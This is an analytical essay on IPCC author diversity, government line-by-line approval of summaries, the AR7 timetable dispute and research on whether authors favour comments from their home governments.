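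Authors also differ on when it is polite to speak. In the early meetings, Valérie Masson-Delmotte, who co-chaired Working Group I in AR6, saw tension between people from the United States and Europe, who were used to speaking up and disagreeing with whoever was in charge, and people from places such as Asia, who expected to wait until someone called on them. A coordinating lead author from a developing country told O'Reilly and colleagues that some team members who disliked speaking in a group had very good ideas when approached one-to-one.

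The loudest speakers may be acting out of panic rather than contempt. When one of Standring and Lidskog's interviewees asked some of them about it, they said they were panicking because the issue was so important and the deadline so close that they felt they had to push things through. The same interviewee thought that diversity training had overlooked men from the Global South who were not native English speakers and were "silenced as well". *Climate for Women in Climate Science* (Gay-Antaki and Liverman, 2018), which had earlier collected the views of more than 100 women authors, considered nationality, race and command of English as well as gender.

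English also restricts what authors can bring to the discussion. A fifth of Working Group I respondents said their chapter had considered literature in other languages, but only about 11 of the report's 13,500 references were not in English. A lead author from Asia, however, argued that the IPCC should keep to English-language studies in well-known journals.

Colleagues may also fail to recognise an author's expertise. At the first Working Group I meeting of AR6, an author complained that his team had nobody who knew a certain subject. When an early-career colleague said it was her speciality, he asked who her supervisor had been. She complained to a co-chair, who raised the matter in front of nearly 200 authors. The man said that authors should "learn to be adults" and left the IPCC after the meeting.

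Researchers in countries with few research universities have more difficulty finding a famous supervisor or employer. One interviewee, who had left a job during the cycle, told O'Reilly and colleagues, "If you do not have a good affiliation, you are nothing". Practitioners, such as city officials who plan for floods, struggle in teams that work by academic rules. Slade and colleagues add that some teams undervalued regional expertise. This could be the most serious obstacle for the Malawian hydrologist, because her knowledge of floods in informal settlements is the main reason for appointing her.

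The strongest criticism comes from AR6 authors. Caretta and Maharaj (2024) drew on their own experience in a two-page comment, *Diversity in IPCC author's composition does not equate to inclusion*. Shobha Maharaj, a small-islands scientist and now a coordinating lead author in AR7, then led a longer preprint, *Adverse Climate*, with 21 authors from about 20 countries. *Adverse Climate* collects first-person accounts, mainly from Working Group II, and argues that privileged scientists claim recognition on merit while ignoring the advantages that helped them earn it. According to the preprint, colleagues marginalised Southern authors' contributions even when discussing supposedly objective science, and often accepted other forms of knowledge only after Western scientific methods had verified them.

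In the *FAQs* that accompany the preprint, Maharaj writes that the aim is to strengthen the IPCC. Maharaj acknowledges improvements in AR7, including wider access to journals, but warns against complacency about AR7's figure of 51 per cent. The accounts deserve attention partly because several of the authors still work for the IPCC and took a personal risk by publishing them. But they come from people who chose to write about exclusion, so they can't show how common it was.

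### Authors who contribute little

Organisers also complain that some appointees do almost nothing, leaving the work to their colleagues. "We had people in our chapter who did zero work," one coordinating lead author told O'Reilly and colleagues. Slade and colleagues report that governments sometimes nominate such people again in the next cycle. Bureau members may not know about the earlier problem, or may decide they need the person for regional or overall balance.

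Authors are difficult to remove once appointed. In AR6 the Working Groups first asked non-contributors to do more and then, if nothing changed, asked them to withdraw. With only four author meetings and short review periods, time often ran out before this process was finished. Some Bureau members were also wary of changing a team in case governments complained about its balance. Inactive authors therefore usually kept their title, although many people who wanted a place had been turned down.

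The evidence does not establish that wider representation weakens the IPCC's author teams. Neither Slade and colleagues nor O'Reilly and colleagues break down non-contributors by country. The coordinating lead author quoted above blamed well-known scientists who were used to having postdocs do everything for them, which sounds more like a large, well-funded laboratory than a small university in a poor country. Other authors fell ill, had family troubles or lived through a war.

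Some authors who seem not to contribute may have faced the obstacles described above. An author who misses a meeting because of visa problems, can't open the shared document and can't be heard on calls will look idle to colleagues. A Bureau that drops inactive authors without asking why they were inactive could remove the ones it worked hardest to recruit.

Chapter scientists, usually early-career researchers who assist a team, and contributing authors sometimes wrote as much as lead authors but were left out of the report's citation. Some people in the IPCC objected to promoting them, arguing that only certain lead authors could afford a research assistant and that paying for one should not be an indirect route to authorship. Rewarding every substantial contribution would be fairer to the assistants, but it might also increase the number of authors from rich institutions.

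Balance and capacity can still conflict, because a chapter team needs people who can deliver text on time. One interviewee told Standring and Lidskog that half a dozen well-chosen white European men could write a very good report, but that it would have a fraction of the impact because nobody would see it as representing world science. Another saw appointments partly as an investment, since IPCC authors join international networks that help them publish later. If so, a Bureau that appoints only people with strong publication records will miss some who would have built such a record through the work. But the Bureau also has a report to finish, and the rest of the team must cover for an appointment that does not work out.

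### Who answers the surveys

The survey of Working Group I had a response rate of 65 per cent overall and 90 per cent among coordinating lead authors. But Africans made up 9 per cent of the authors and only 3 per cent of the respondents, or about five people. By these figures, roughly three-quarters of the European authors replied and at most about a quarter of the African ones. When the survey compares "developing" and "developed" countries, the developing-country answers therefore come mostly from Asia and Latin America. Connors and colleagues also point out that authors who dropped out of the work probably did not fill in the survey, so it is likely to understate the obstacles.

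More Africans answered the Task Group's survey (nearly 50 people, or 9 per cent of respondents), but only about a third of the people it was sent to replied. Some 24 per cent of respondents said that limited writing skills held them back, while 64 per cent said the same of others. Either people are reluctant to admit to poor writing or they underrate their colleagues' writing, and the survey can't show which.

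There are also fewer independent sources than publications, because some of the same people appear in more than one. One of Tandon's main sources on Southern authors is Saheb, whose shock at their treatment also opens an article on the subject in The Intercept (2022). Maharaj co-wrote the short comment and led the preprint. Sarah Connors worked on both the Working Group I survey and the article by Slade and colleagues. The survey's other authors included the group's two co-chairs, who had run the process that respondents were asked to judge.

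Even without a random sample, personal accounts are good evidence that particular things happened, such as a missing transit visa stopping an author in Frankfurt or the library service requiring a request to a librarian. They are much weaker evidence of how often such things happen or whether they are becoming less common, although many authors told O'Reilly and colleagues that AR6 was far more inclusive than AR5. They are weakest as evidence of whether exclusion changed the assessment. O'Reilly and colleagues conclude that the views of established white men from Europe and America were often over-represented in the final report. That is plausible given what they saw and heard, but confirming it would require comparing what different authors proposed with what the final chapters said.

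### What an assessment body can change

The IPCC could remove some of these obstacles, mostly at modest cost. It can buy proper journal access, choose software that works in every author's country and book more humane flights. Slade and colleagues note that a year of broadband and the necessary software could often cost less than a single flight. Other changes cost almost nothing, such as rotating the hours of online meetings or keeping track of who speaks.

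These problems have evidently persisted in AR7. In September 2025 the IPCC held a meeting in Geneva on diversity and inclusion, with 114 participants. The IPCC published the draft recommendations in March 2026, though participants did not agree on all of them. They include monitoring speaking times, staggering difficult hours, giving authors adequate access to literature and technology, and reviewing the Trust Fund. The fund's list of eligible countries may be out of date, since many countries it supports are richer than several it does not. Participants also asked whether eligibility should depend on citizenship or residence, because some of the money may now be going to institutions in the Global North.

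The IPCC can only partly influence other obstacles. It can hold meetings in countries that are easier to enter and send invitations early, but consulates decide who gets a visa. It can also train focal points and publicise that observer organisations can nominate authors, but it can't make a ministry nominate anyone.

The IPCC has little control over national research budgets, university teaching loads, electricity supplies or politics. Politics can affect authors from rich countries too. During AR6, the Trump administration refused to pay for Patrick Gonzalez, a climate scientist at the US National Park Service, to travel to IPCC meetings. Gonzalez paid his own way and took part under his affiliation with the University of California, Berkeley. A hydrologist in Malawi could get her fare from the IPCC Trust Fund, but she would still need her university to find someone to teach her classes.

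## How governments shape the summaries line by line

A government with no authors in a chapter can still influence the IPCC's Summary for Policymakers, because it can object to any sentence. Hughes argues that countries with little scientific weight, such as the Caribbean islands, have to influence an assessment at this stage. But any government can also use the approval session to make a finding vaguer or remove it.

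### An approval session, step by step

An approval session lasts about five days in person, though in AR6 the Working Groups held theirs online over two weeks. Beforehand, governments send written comments on the final draft, and the drafters have roughly two weeks to respond. The co-chairs then decide when to release the revised text, often only a day or even an hour before the session opens. If they release it early, governments have time to prepare detailed objections, but a late release can fill the first hours with complaints. Late release is presumably hardest on a delegate who has to read thirty dense pages alone.

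Delegations sit in alphabetical order by country, with observers and most of the authors at the back of the hall. The co-chairs share the podium with support staff and the authors whose passage is under discussion. By custom, the co-chair from the developing country opens the session, and the co-chair from the developed country then runs most of it.

The text appears on a large screen with the current passage highlighted in yellow. An author explains the passage and points to the evidence in the full report, and the chair then calls on delegations that want to speak. If none do, the passage stays as written. Almost everyone has an opinion on the general introduction, because discussing it takes no specialist knowledge, and for some governments commenting on it is their main contribution to the meeting. Delegates are often still arguing over the first few paragraphs at the end of the second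 day.

When a delegation proposes a change, the authors say whether the new wording agrees with the chapter behind it. In *Governmental Approval*, Kari De Pryck, who observed meetings of the Panel between 2014 and 2022, describes what happens to a disputed sentence. If only a few delegations remain unhappy, the chair sends them with the authors to a "huddle", an informal talk at the back of the hall or in a corridor. If many are unhappy, the chair sets up a contact group, which meets in its own room and is led by two government delegates, one from a developed and one from a developing country. Either group may finish in minutes, but a contact group can go on for days. The group's wording then returns to the full session, where someone may object again.

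If no wording satisfies everyone, the IPCC can record the disagreement of a few governments in a footnote or in the minutes, or the governments can agree to delete the passage.

Governments dislike being named in footnotes, so the threat of one can persuade them to drop an objection. At the approval of Working Group I's second report in Madrid in 1995, the Saudi delegation stayed away from a small group working on acceptable language, then objected when the group brought its text back to the full meeting. Ben Santer, a lead author, lost his temper. The head of the Saudi delegation, Mohammad Al Sabban, replied that an author's job was to serve governments and not to have independent opinions. No other country supported the objection, and Saudi Arabia withdrew it rather than appear alone in a footnote.

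Chairs also use timing to get agreement. According to Hughes, experienced chairs go slowly at first, so that delegates feel heard, and press harder as the deadline approaches. Most sessions run through the final night. After the interpreters go home, the small groups work only in English.

### What governments can and cannot change

Governments can reword, reorder, add to or cut the summary, but they cannot edit the chapters or add a finding that the full report does not support. The authors judge whether a change is consistent with the chapters, and the IPCC would face severe criticism if it overruled them. This protection is strong but informal, and everyone in the room presses the authors to compromise.

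Authors have less protection against deletion, because leaving a finding out of the summary doesn't contradict the chapter it came from. Their main defence is to threaten to resign. John Broome, a philosopher who worked on AR5's Synthesis Report, recalled that governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice. When authors threatened to resign, the delegates became more cooperative, and the two sides reached agreement the next day.

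Most changes are small, and many make the text clearer. Delegates can tell authors when a sentence is too abstract for a ministry to use, and many know the UN climate negotiations far better than the scientists do. But the additions make the summaries longer. In AR4 and AR5 they grew by between 17 and 53 per cent on average, and Working Group III's summary for AR6 grew from 31 pages to 53. Hughes suspects that some governments may have wanted it to be too long to reach many readers.

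Governments can also narrow a finding by adding one word. During the approval of that summary, Saudi Arabia intervened at least seven times to add "unabated" to statements about cutting emissions. The word limits a statement to emissions that aren't captured or otherwise reduced, which leaves room to keep using oil and gas with carbon capture.

Governments also influence sentences that they never discuss in the approval session. Authors read the written comments, learn which phrases are likely to cause trouble and sometimes leave a point out beforehand. Anyone who studies only the session will therefore underestimate how much governments affect the text.

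### Who attends and who speaks

Hughes used participant lists to compare delegations at the sessions that approved five Synthesis Reports between 1990 and 2023. On average, 111 governments attended each session, with 2.5 delegates each. Of the 177 countries that attended at least once, 104 typically sent one person. Only 42 countries attended all five sessions.

A lone delegate cannot follow both the main session and a contact group, and several contact groups often meet at once. If Malawi sends one official, that person has to choose between, say, the paragraph on flood losses and the one on finance. But size matters less once a delegation can cover several rooms. An experienced delegate told Hughes that three or four people were enough, or perhaps five, if they had a range of expertise. Japan had the largest average delegation, at 15 people, but spoke much less in AR6 than India, whose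 delegations have averaged 2.8 people, with six at the AR6 synthesis session. Paying for a second and third delegate from each of the poorest countries would probably improve balance more than any limit on the largest teams.

Hughes measured how often each government spoke during the approval of the three AR6 Working Group summaries by counting its appearances in the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service that IISD runs from inside the meetings. The European Union and its members accounted for 24 per cent of recorded interventions, India for 15 per cent, Saudi Arabia for 11 per cent and the United States for 9 per cent, together more than half. About 30 governments did most of the talking, and the other 70 or so that usually attend said little.

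These counts show who took part but not who succeeded, since a government can intervene either to keep the authors' wording or to remove it. They also miss much of the bargaining, because the Bulletin names countries that speak in the full session but not in the huddles and contact groups where governments settle the most difficult wording.

Preparation may matter as much as attendance. Delegates have to argue from the full report, which has more than 1,000 pages per Working Group, and wealthier governments ask experts across several ministries to read it first. In an IPCC survey of focal points, six of the 19 respondents from developing countries and economies in transition had not reviewed any of the AR3 or AR4 reports. Hughes thinks the real share was higher, because offices that do little are also unlikely to answer surveys. Without such a review, a delegate can comment on the general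 message but can seldom challenge a number.

Many developing countries don't attend IPCC plenaries. An average of 75 came to the four held between 2014 and 2016, compared with 134 at the UN climate conferences of the same years. Their governments evidently find it easier to send people to the negotiations than to meetings on the science that informs them.

### Developing countries with opposed interests

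Saudi Arabia has sent skilled, well-briefed delegates since the beginning. Al Sabban was the country's chief negotiator at the UN climate talks for more than twenty years and advised its oil minister. In the early assessments, the delegation questioned how certain the findings were and tried to stop authors from singling out carbon dioxide among the greenhouse gases. By AR6 it was focusing more on statements about fossil fuels. Hughes points out that other countries with large fossil-fuel interests can stay quiet and let the Saudis object.

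China said little in the first two cycles but was sending about 15 delegates by AR4. It then joined Saudi Arabia in trying to soften the finding that human emissions had "very likely" caused most of the recent warming, but the published summary kept that wording. In AR6 China made only 3 per cent of the recorded interventions, a fifth of India's share. It may still have been interested but preferred small groups or left others to make its points.

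India's recent interventions have often concerned the fairness of the process. At the Panel's meeting in Bangkok in March 2026, India said that the IPCC had not seriously considered points that developing countries raised during AR6, and that this had made the approvals harder. But India also joined Saudi Arabia in demanding that Working Group I delete the record of a workshop on climate tipping points from a progress report, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–27 March 2026* (2026). Both countries objected to the science and to how the workshop had come about.

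Small island states usually want the opposite of what Saudi Arabia wants. Saint Lucia, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Trinidad and Tobago together made 6 per cent of AR6 interventions, twice China's share. They often supported the authors and often spoke about the 1.5°C goal, loss and damage, and the urgency of cutting emissions. Islands with a common position can divide the contact groups among themselves and repeat one another's points in the hall, which partly makes up for their small delegations.

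They also bring in outside experts. Saint Kitts and Nevis first appeared on the list for a Synthesis Report approval in AR6, and three of its four delegates came from Climate Analytics, an international research and policy institute. This is a practical way for a very small government to take part in a technical argument, but it is unclear how much of the resulting influence belongs to the islanders and how much to the institute.

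In Bangkok the Panel even argued about whether its minutes should reveal these divisions. Germany and France wanted the minutes to name the country that made each point. Saudi Arabia proposed attributing each statement only to a developed or a developing country, so readers would not be able to tell a Saudi objection from one by Antigua and Barbuda.

### The 2014 dispute over country groups

In April 2014 governments met in Berlin to approve Working Group III's summary for AR5. The draft grouped countries by income and showed each group's greenhouse gas emissions. By the end of the week the governments had deleted four figures and all the paragraphs that went with them.

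The older grouping divided countries by whether they belonged to Annex I, the climate convention's list of industrialised countries. Only those countries had to meet numerical emissions targets under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol. Income groups divided countries differently. At the time, the World Bank classed Saudi Arabia as high-income; China, Brazil and South Africa as upper-middle-income; India as lower-middle-income; and Malawi as low-income. None of them is in Annex I. A figure based on income would therefore have separated China's emissions from Malawi's and grouped Saudi Arabia's with Germany's.

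Governments were then negotiating the treaty that became the Paris Agreement, and one of the main issues was which countries should have to cut emissions. A figure showing rapid emissions growth in upper-middle-income countries would have helped anyone who wanted those countries to accept targets. The governments that opposed grouping countries by income gave this as their reason, saying policymakers would use the summary in the negotiations.

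Governments had disagreed about the old country categories for years. Hughes found that many developed countries had wanted AR5 to examine them, and that larger emitters among the developing countries had already resisted this when the Panel approved the report's outline. Reviewers repeated the argument in written comments on the final draft. One, whose position Hughes places with the developed countries, complained that labels such as "developing" and "Annex I" were too broad to be useful. Another disputed the statement that developed countries bore much of the responsibility for climate change, on the grounds that developing countries had produced 48 per cent of all emissions between 1850 and 2010.

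China objected that the draft focused on 2000 to 2010, when China's emissions were growing quickly, and neglected the longer record of emissions and each country's population. There were also requests from the same side for the summary to mention the historical responsibility of developed countries.

Each side had a reasonable scientific point as well as an interest. Annual emissions in the 2000s show where emissions were growing, while cumulative emissions per person show who has used most of the atmosphere's capacity. The first measure draws attention to China and the second to the United States and Britain. Authors can calculate both correctly but still have to decide which to put in a short summary.

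A contact group met over three days without finding a solution. The governments then removed the figures and paragraphs, along with references to the related material in the chapters. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin does not name the speakers in these groups, so its account doesn't show which delegations held out to the end.

The same session also cut material on international cooperation. Robert Stavins, an economist who had drafted it, complained in a letter to the IPCC's leaders and later published the letter and the deleted text on a personal blog. Some authors said the document had become a summary by policymakers rather than for them.

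In three commentaries in the journal *Science* that July, people who had worked on the report interpreted the episode differently. In *Getting Serious About Categorizing Countries*, Victor, Gerlagh and Baiocchi (2014) treated the deletion as a loss of useful evidence. According to *Governmental Approval*, they were among the researchers who wanted the IPCC to give more prominence to its chapters and Technical Summaries, which governments are less likely to have toned down.

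Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha (2014), in *Political Implications of Data Presentation*, put more weight on the negotiations outside the room. They described country grouping as perhaps the most contentious issue in those negotiations, because of its link to national commitments. If so, the categories that the assessment's authors chose already favoured one side's case, and politics did not suppress a neutral fact.

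Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired Working Group III, and Jan Minx, who led its support staff, wrote the third commentary, *Mapmakers and Navigators, Facts and Values* (2014). They compared authors to mapmakers, who show the possible routes and where they lead, and governments to navigators, who choose among them. The comparison gives each side a job, but a mapmaker also has to decide what to draw, and the Berlin dispute was over that decision.

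Dubash and colleagues better explain why the session failed, and Victor and colleagues are right about what readers lost. The summary could have shown emissions by income, by Annex I status, per person and over time for readers to compare. China had asked for something similar, although adding figures might only have produced more objections. Deletion also didn't make the text fairer to developing countries as a group. Some of the poorest might have gained from figures that separated their very small emissions from those of the large emerging economies.

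### The argument over AR7's timetable

Governments also decide when the reports appear, and the timing of the AR7 reports has become the most bitter dispute of the cycle. The Paris Agreement requires a "global stocktake" of progress every five years, and the second ends at a UN climate conference in late 2028. Governments are split over whether all three Working Group reports must be finished by then. At the Lima meeting in October 2025, neither side changed its position even after the Panel received a compromise with longer timelines, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27–30 October 2025* (2025).

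By the end of the Addis Ababa meeting in October 2026, there were four options. The approval dates below for each report come from *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026), written for Third World Network, a group of NGOs that favours the slower pace.

| Option | Working Group I | Working Group II | Working Group III |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
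| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Option 3 follows submissions by Saudi Arabia and India. India disliked the label and said it was concerned for scientists in developing countries and for the proper representation of their work. Saudi Arabia argued that a compressed schedule would serve the political priorities of a few countries to the detriment of the rest.

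The argument that speed excludes small delegations is serious. Officials who handle the IPCC alongside other duties would have to review three very long drafts in quick succession, attend three approval sessions and prepare for the UN climate talks. In Bangkok, Kenya asked for a schedule without back-to-back reviews or clashes with the talks. Algeria, Tanzania and Zimbabwe also wanted the Panel to take account of how much developing countries could manage. The figures on delegation size and government reviews support these concerns.

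But some of the smallest delegations want the reports soonest. Antigua and Barbuda proposed approving all three reports between February and April 2028, earlier than any of the final options. In Bangkok, the Cook Islands, Palau, Vanuatu, Samoa and Belize said the faster timetable from the Working Group co-chairs already left enough time for review. Nepal and Bangladesh, which are also poor and highly exposed to climate change, said they trusted the co-chairs. Hungary added that a later deadline does not in itself bring more people into the process. A climate envoy from a Pacific island state told Carbon Brief that it was a "travesty" for a handful of countries to keep delaying science that people at home needed to save lives.

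The approval dates are a partial test of the capacity argument. Option 1 leaves two months between approvals. Option 3 leaves eleven months between the first and second approvals but only three between the second and third. Option 2 spaces them more evenly, with gaps of four and five months, and finishes five months earlier than option 3. A government mainly worried about back-to-back approvals might well prefer option 2, but its workload also depends on the periods for reviewing drafts.

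Many people suspect that some governments want the report on cutting emissions to come too late to inform the stocktake. That would suit countries that sell fossil fuels or expect pressure to set stricter targets. Saudi Arabia's long record of slowing down approval sessions makes the suspicion reasonable. It is less convincing for Kenya or Tanzania, which can support the same dates for different reasons.

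The provisional agenda for the Bangkok meeting left out the timetable because Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, saw no sign that governments would compromise. Saudi Arabia, India, China, Kenya and South Africa all pressed the Panel to discuss it, and Saudi Arabia warned that postponement could also hold up the budget. Several European governments were content to wait, so the delay cannot be explained simply by one side stalling.

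Only 106 countries were present. Antigua and Barbuda said many absent small island states would probably have spoken if they had known the subject would come up. Later, Nepal asked how long the talks would last, since many delegates from developing countries would soon have to leave. The late change to the agenda therefore disadvantaged countries that both camps said they wanted to include.

The fast options also offer less than their supporters hoped. The stocktake's technical phase, in which experts and governments examine the evidence, ends in June 2028. Under options 1 and 4, only the Working Group I report would be finished before then. The other two reports would come out before the final conference, but late in the process.

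Skea had said publication by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026. The Addis Ababa meeting ended without one, and in November scientists working on the reports warned about funding and timelines in an open letter (Berwyn, 2026, *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit*). At the online session in December, governments postponed the decision until their March 2027 meeting in Singapore, which by Skea's estimate is too late for the stocktake. Because the Panel decides by consensus, governments that prefer later dates may get them if there is no agreement on earlier ones.

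Before the online session, more than 30 African governments warned the IPCC about unreliable electricity, poor internet connections, time differences and a lack of suitable rooms. Hamid Abakar Souleymane, a negotiator from Chad, told Carbon Brief that fewer than ten African countries managed to take part. Most of Africa was therefore absent when the IPCC, which was arguing over whether its timetable excluded developing countries, made its latest decisions.

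Those decisions included only a partial budget for 2027, which Skea called a "severe compromise". The IPCC said in a press release that work on all its planned reports could continue. Working Group I co-chair Robert Vautard called the release "misleading" because the work would continue under very difficult conditions, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

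The dispute could do small delegations the most harm through its effect on funding. The IPCC Trust Fund also supports government delegates from developing countries, and it spent more than it received in both 2024 and 2025. In March 2026 the secretariat expected it to run out by the end of 2028 if contributions did not rise. The secretariat's plan for severe cuts would move all meetings online, making permanent the conditions that kept so many African governments away in December.

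Governments agreed in Bangkok to keep holding briefings for delegates before plenary sessions, and 96 per cent of respondents to a survey about an earlier briefing wanted more. But an in-person briefing costs about 530,000 Swiss francs. France suggested holding them online for almost nothing. Kenya replied that virtual meetings would entrench inequality.

### Shared ownership and weaker text

Defenders of line-by-line approval usually argue that governments find it hard to reject a text they have agreed to. In 2009 Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told a UN summit that governments had approved AR4 and therefore had full ownership of it. *Governmental Approval* counts approval among the main reasons policymakers regard the IPCC as legitimate, and campaigners have used the summaries as evidence in court.

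Governments' ownership of the summaries has limits, though. The United States approved the summary of the 2018 special report on 1.5°C of warming, but had the minutes record that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. A few months later the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia refused to "welcome" the report at the UN climate conference, even though they had accepted every line of its summary.

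Governments can also correct the authors during approval. Working Group III's report for the second assessment, in the mid-1990s, included estimates that put a higher monetary value on a statistical life in rich countries than in poor ones. Developing-country governments would not accept this in the summary, and the IPCC had to hold an extra session to finish the text. Economists could explain that the method reflects what people are able to pay to reduce a risk, but the governments were entitled to object to a value judgement about their own citizens, which the authors had not removed themselves.

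Whether shared ownership is worth the weaker text seems to depend on the subject. Approval has weakened the text on physical science relatively little. Saudi Arabia and China failed to remove "very likely" from AR4, and a statement about human responsibility for warming is more persuasive because oil exporters have accepted it. Approval has weakened the text much more on who should cut emissions and whether existing treaties work. Negotiators could use these findings most directly, so governments have the most reason to remove them. Nobody can measure the overall effect precisely, because no IPCC report exists both with and without government approval.

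Some researchers would move the most controversial political questions to a separate process, free of government influence. This would protect findings like the Berlin figures, but it would also remove the stage at which a country with few or no authors can object to how others have described it. The change would be fair to such countries only if the experts in the new process came from a much wider range of places than the people who wrote the existing summaries.

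## Whether authorship changes what the reports say

Authors decide which of the governments' written comments on a draft summary to accept, so their nationality could affect the final text. Crippa and Bayer (2026), in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, tested this for Working Group III's 2022 summary on cutting emissions by checking whether authors accepted more comments from the governments of the countries where they worked.

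Governments sent 4,954 comments on a draft of about 40 pages. Crippa and Bayer excluded the European Union's comments, purely editorial corrections, and comments that made several points or covered several passages, which left 3,646. Two research assistants compared the draft with the revised text and counted a comment as accepted if the draft's authors had changed anything to address its point, even if their wording differed from the comment's. They recorded separately whether the authors had deleted text in response. The assistants agreed on acceptance for 86 per cent of comments and on deletion for 94 per cent.

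Crippa and Bayer used the chapter references that follow every passage of the summary to find out who had handled each comment. For example, the United States asked about a figure in which solar panels and onshore wind turbines had similar capacity, but wind supplied twice as much electricity. The figure drew on two chapters with 12 authors each, and three of those 24 authors (12.5 per cent) worked at American universities. The authors accepted the comment and explained in the caption that wind turbines produce about twice as much electricity as solar panels of the same capacity.

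The study assigns authors to countries by workplace rather than citizenship, so it would count Yamina Saheb as French. About 77 per cent of the authors were citizens of the country where they worked.

### Comments from an author's own country

The authors accepted 31 per cent of all comments, but 37 per cent of those from the United States and Germany and 43 per cent of Australia's. All three countries had many authors. They also have well-staffed ministries, and two of them write in their first language, so their comments might have done well anyway. Some passages are also easier to change than others. Crippa and Bayer therefore estimated this equation:

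A = βS + α(country) + γ(passage) + ε

A is 1 if the authors accepted the comment and 0 if not. S is the percentage of the responsible authors who work in the commenting country, and β is the change in the probability of acceptance for each extra percentage point in S. ε covers everything the model leaves out.

α and γ are fixed effects. Each country has its own α, which absorbs anything that helps or hurts its comments throughout the summary, such as good English. Each passage has its own γ, which absorbs anything that makes the passage easier or harder for every government to change. The model then compares, for instance, Britain's success on passages with many British authors to its success on passages with few, allowing for how other governments did on the same passages.

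For university academics, β was 0.007. British academics made up 12 per cent of the team responsible for a paragraph on energy demand. According to the model, this made the authors about 0.09, or nine percentage points, more likely to accept a British comment on it. (Multiplying 12 by 0.007 gives 0.084, so the published figure presumably uses an unrounded β.)

When academics from the commenting country make up about a third of the team rather than none of it, the modelled probability of acceptance rises from 0.43 to 0.63. The lower figure is above the raw rate of 31 per cent, although a country with no authors on the team should do worse than average. This is probably because a model with fixed effects has a separate starting level for each combination of country and passage, and the figure for a graph depends on how the researchers choose or average those levels. The equivalent figure for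 deletions starts at 0.04, below the raw rate of 8 per cent. A simpler version of the model without fixed effects puts acceptance at 0.29 for a country with no academics on the team, much closer to the raw rate. The finding is therefore the 20-point difference, and 0.43 is not a realistic acceptance rate for countries without authors.

### Favouritism or better comments

Crippa and Bayer argue that authors favour their home governments because it helps their careers. Governments appoint scientists to national commissions, and a report that draws attention to a field can help its researchers win public money. On this account, officials don't need to pressure anyone. Crippa and Bayer's evidence is that the effect is strongest for university academics and statistically insignificant for authors who work in ministries, companies or international organisations. But this contrast is weak, because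 the estimate for the second group is 0.005, only slightly below the academics' 0.007, and it is less precise.

The comments themselves may also be better. The fixed effects remove a country's general advantage, but not an advantage on one subject. If Britain has many specialists in energy demand, more of them will write that chapter, and the British government will also find it easier to get good advice on what the chapter says, perhaps from the same people. Crippa and Bayer got nearly the same result after adjusting for the length, readability and vocabulary of each comment, but these don't measure whether a comment was correct.

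The association is also weaker for the authors closest to the text. A country's comments are accepted about seven percentage points more often when at least one academic from that country is among all the chapter authors, and about four points more often when one is among the authors named on the summary itself. If favouritism were the main cause, one would expect the difference to be larger for the summary's authors.

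To learn more about motives, Crippa and Bayer invited all 1,201 AR5 and AR6 authors to take a survey in late 2025, and 225 took part. Sixty per cent said visibility as an expert was a reason for joining the IPCC, and about a quarter mentioned building a record for future appointments. Two-thirds thought IPCC reports influenced research priorities in their country. About half had experienced, or had heard colleagues describe, a conflict between protecting the report's integrity and promoting their own research. But respondents were sceptical when asked directly whether authors accept government comments in order to "seed their personal research agendas", with an average answer between "rather implausible" and neutral.

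The survey also contained an experiment. Respondents read six invented statements in the style of an IPCC summary, each with an invented government comment, and said whether they would change the text. Each comment was randomly attributed to either the government of the country where the respondent worked or another government, with about half going to each. The 167 people who completed this part accepted about 54 per cent of comments from other governments and about five percentage points fewer from their own. The difference could easily be due to chance, and it is in the opposite direction from the one Crippa and Bayer had predicted.

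Crippa and Bayer attribute the result to differences between the experiment and real IPCC work. IPCC authors decide in teams and can justify a change by pointing to the full report. Participants in the experiment decided alone, had no report to point to, and may have been wary of looking partisan. Crippa and Bayer acknowledge that they developed this explanation after seeing the results. They also estimate that they would have needed about 400 respondents to detect an effect as small as the one they measured.

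Their explanation is possible, but the experiment deserves more weight than they give it, because it is the only part of the study in which the comment stays the same whichever government sends it. If governments do better with authors from their own country because they send those authors better comments, the advantage should disappear in the experiment, and it did. The experiment had too few respondents to settle the matter. The study gives good evidence that a government's comments do better when academics from its country are on the team, but much weaker evidence that favouritism is the reason.

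### What this means for countries with few authors

Countries without authors are at a disadvantage on either explanation. They have nobody on the team who might be sympathetic, and they probably have fewer specialists to help write a persuasive comment. Going by the seven-point estimate, even one academic on a team could make some difference to a small country.

Only 42 of the IPCC's 195 member governments commented on the draft. The final dataset contains 540 comments from the United States, 393 from France, 381 from Britain and 241 from Germany, which together make up 43 per cent of the total.

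On these estimates, if Malawi sent ten comments, having a Malawian academic on every relevant team would lead to less than one extra change. If Malawi instead sent 50 comments and had the average success rate, the authors would accept about 15. Saint Lucia had few or no authors, but it sent many comments and had a high acceptance rate. In the short run, paying for someone to help a small ministry review the draft would probably change more of the text than appointing one more author.

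Wider authorship would also redistribute this advantage without removing it. If more academics from India and Brazil joined the teams, the Indian and Brazilian governments might have more of their comments accepted. That would be fairer than the present situation, in which rich countries get most of the advantage, but Malawi would gain nothing.

### Which governments comment, and on what

The same comments show what governments try to change. In *Government Influence in Information Production in International Organizations*, Bayer and Crippa (2025) compared the number of comments on 40 parts of the draft with each country's economic interests. Governments with more oil wealth per person commented more throughout. Their model predicts about three comments per passage from Spain, which has almost no oil, and eight to nine from Norway.

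It is less reliable at the extreme. For Saudi Arabia, it predicts almost 13 comments per passage, or more than 500 in all, but the later study counted 202. The comments that study excluded are unlikely to make up the difference.

Other interests mattered only for particular subjects. Governments with large industrial sectors were more likely to comment on passages about carbon capture and storage, and those with large farming sectors on passages about agriculture and land use. In both cases, a country well above average was about 40 percentage points more likely to comment than an average one. High beef consumption had a smaller effect on comments about land use. Small island states also seemed to comment more on carbon capture, but that estimate is too uncertain to rely on.

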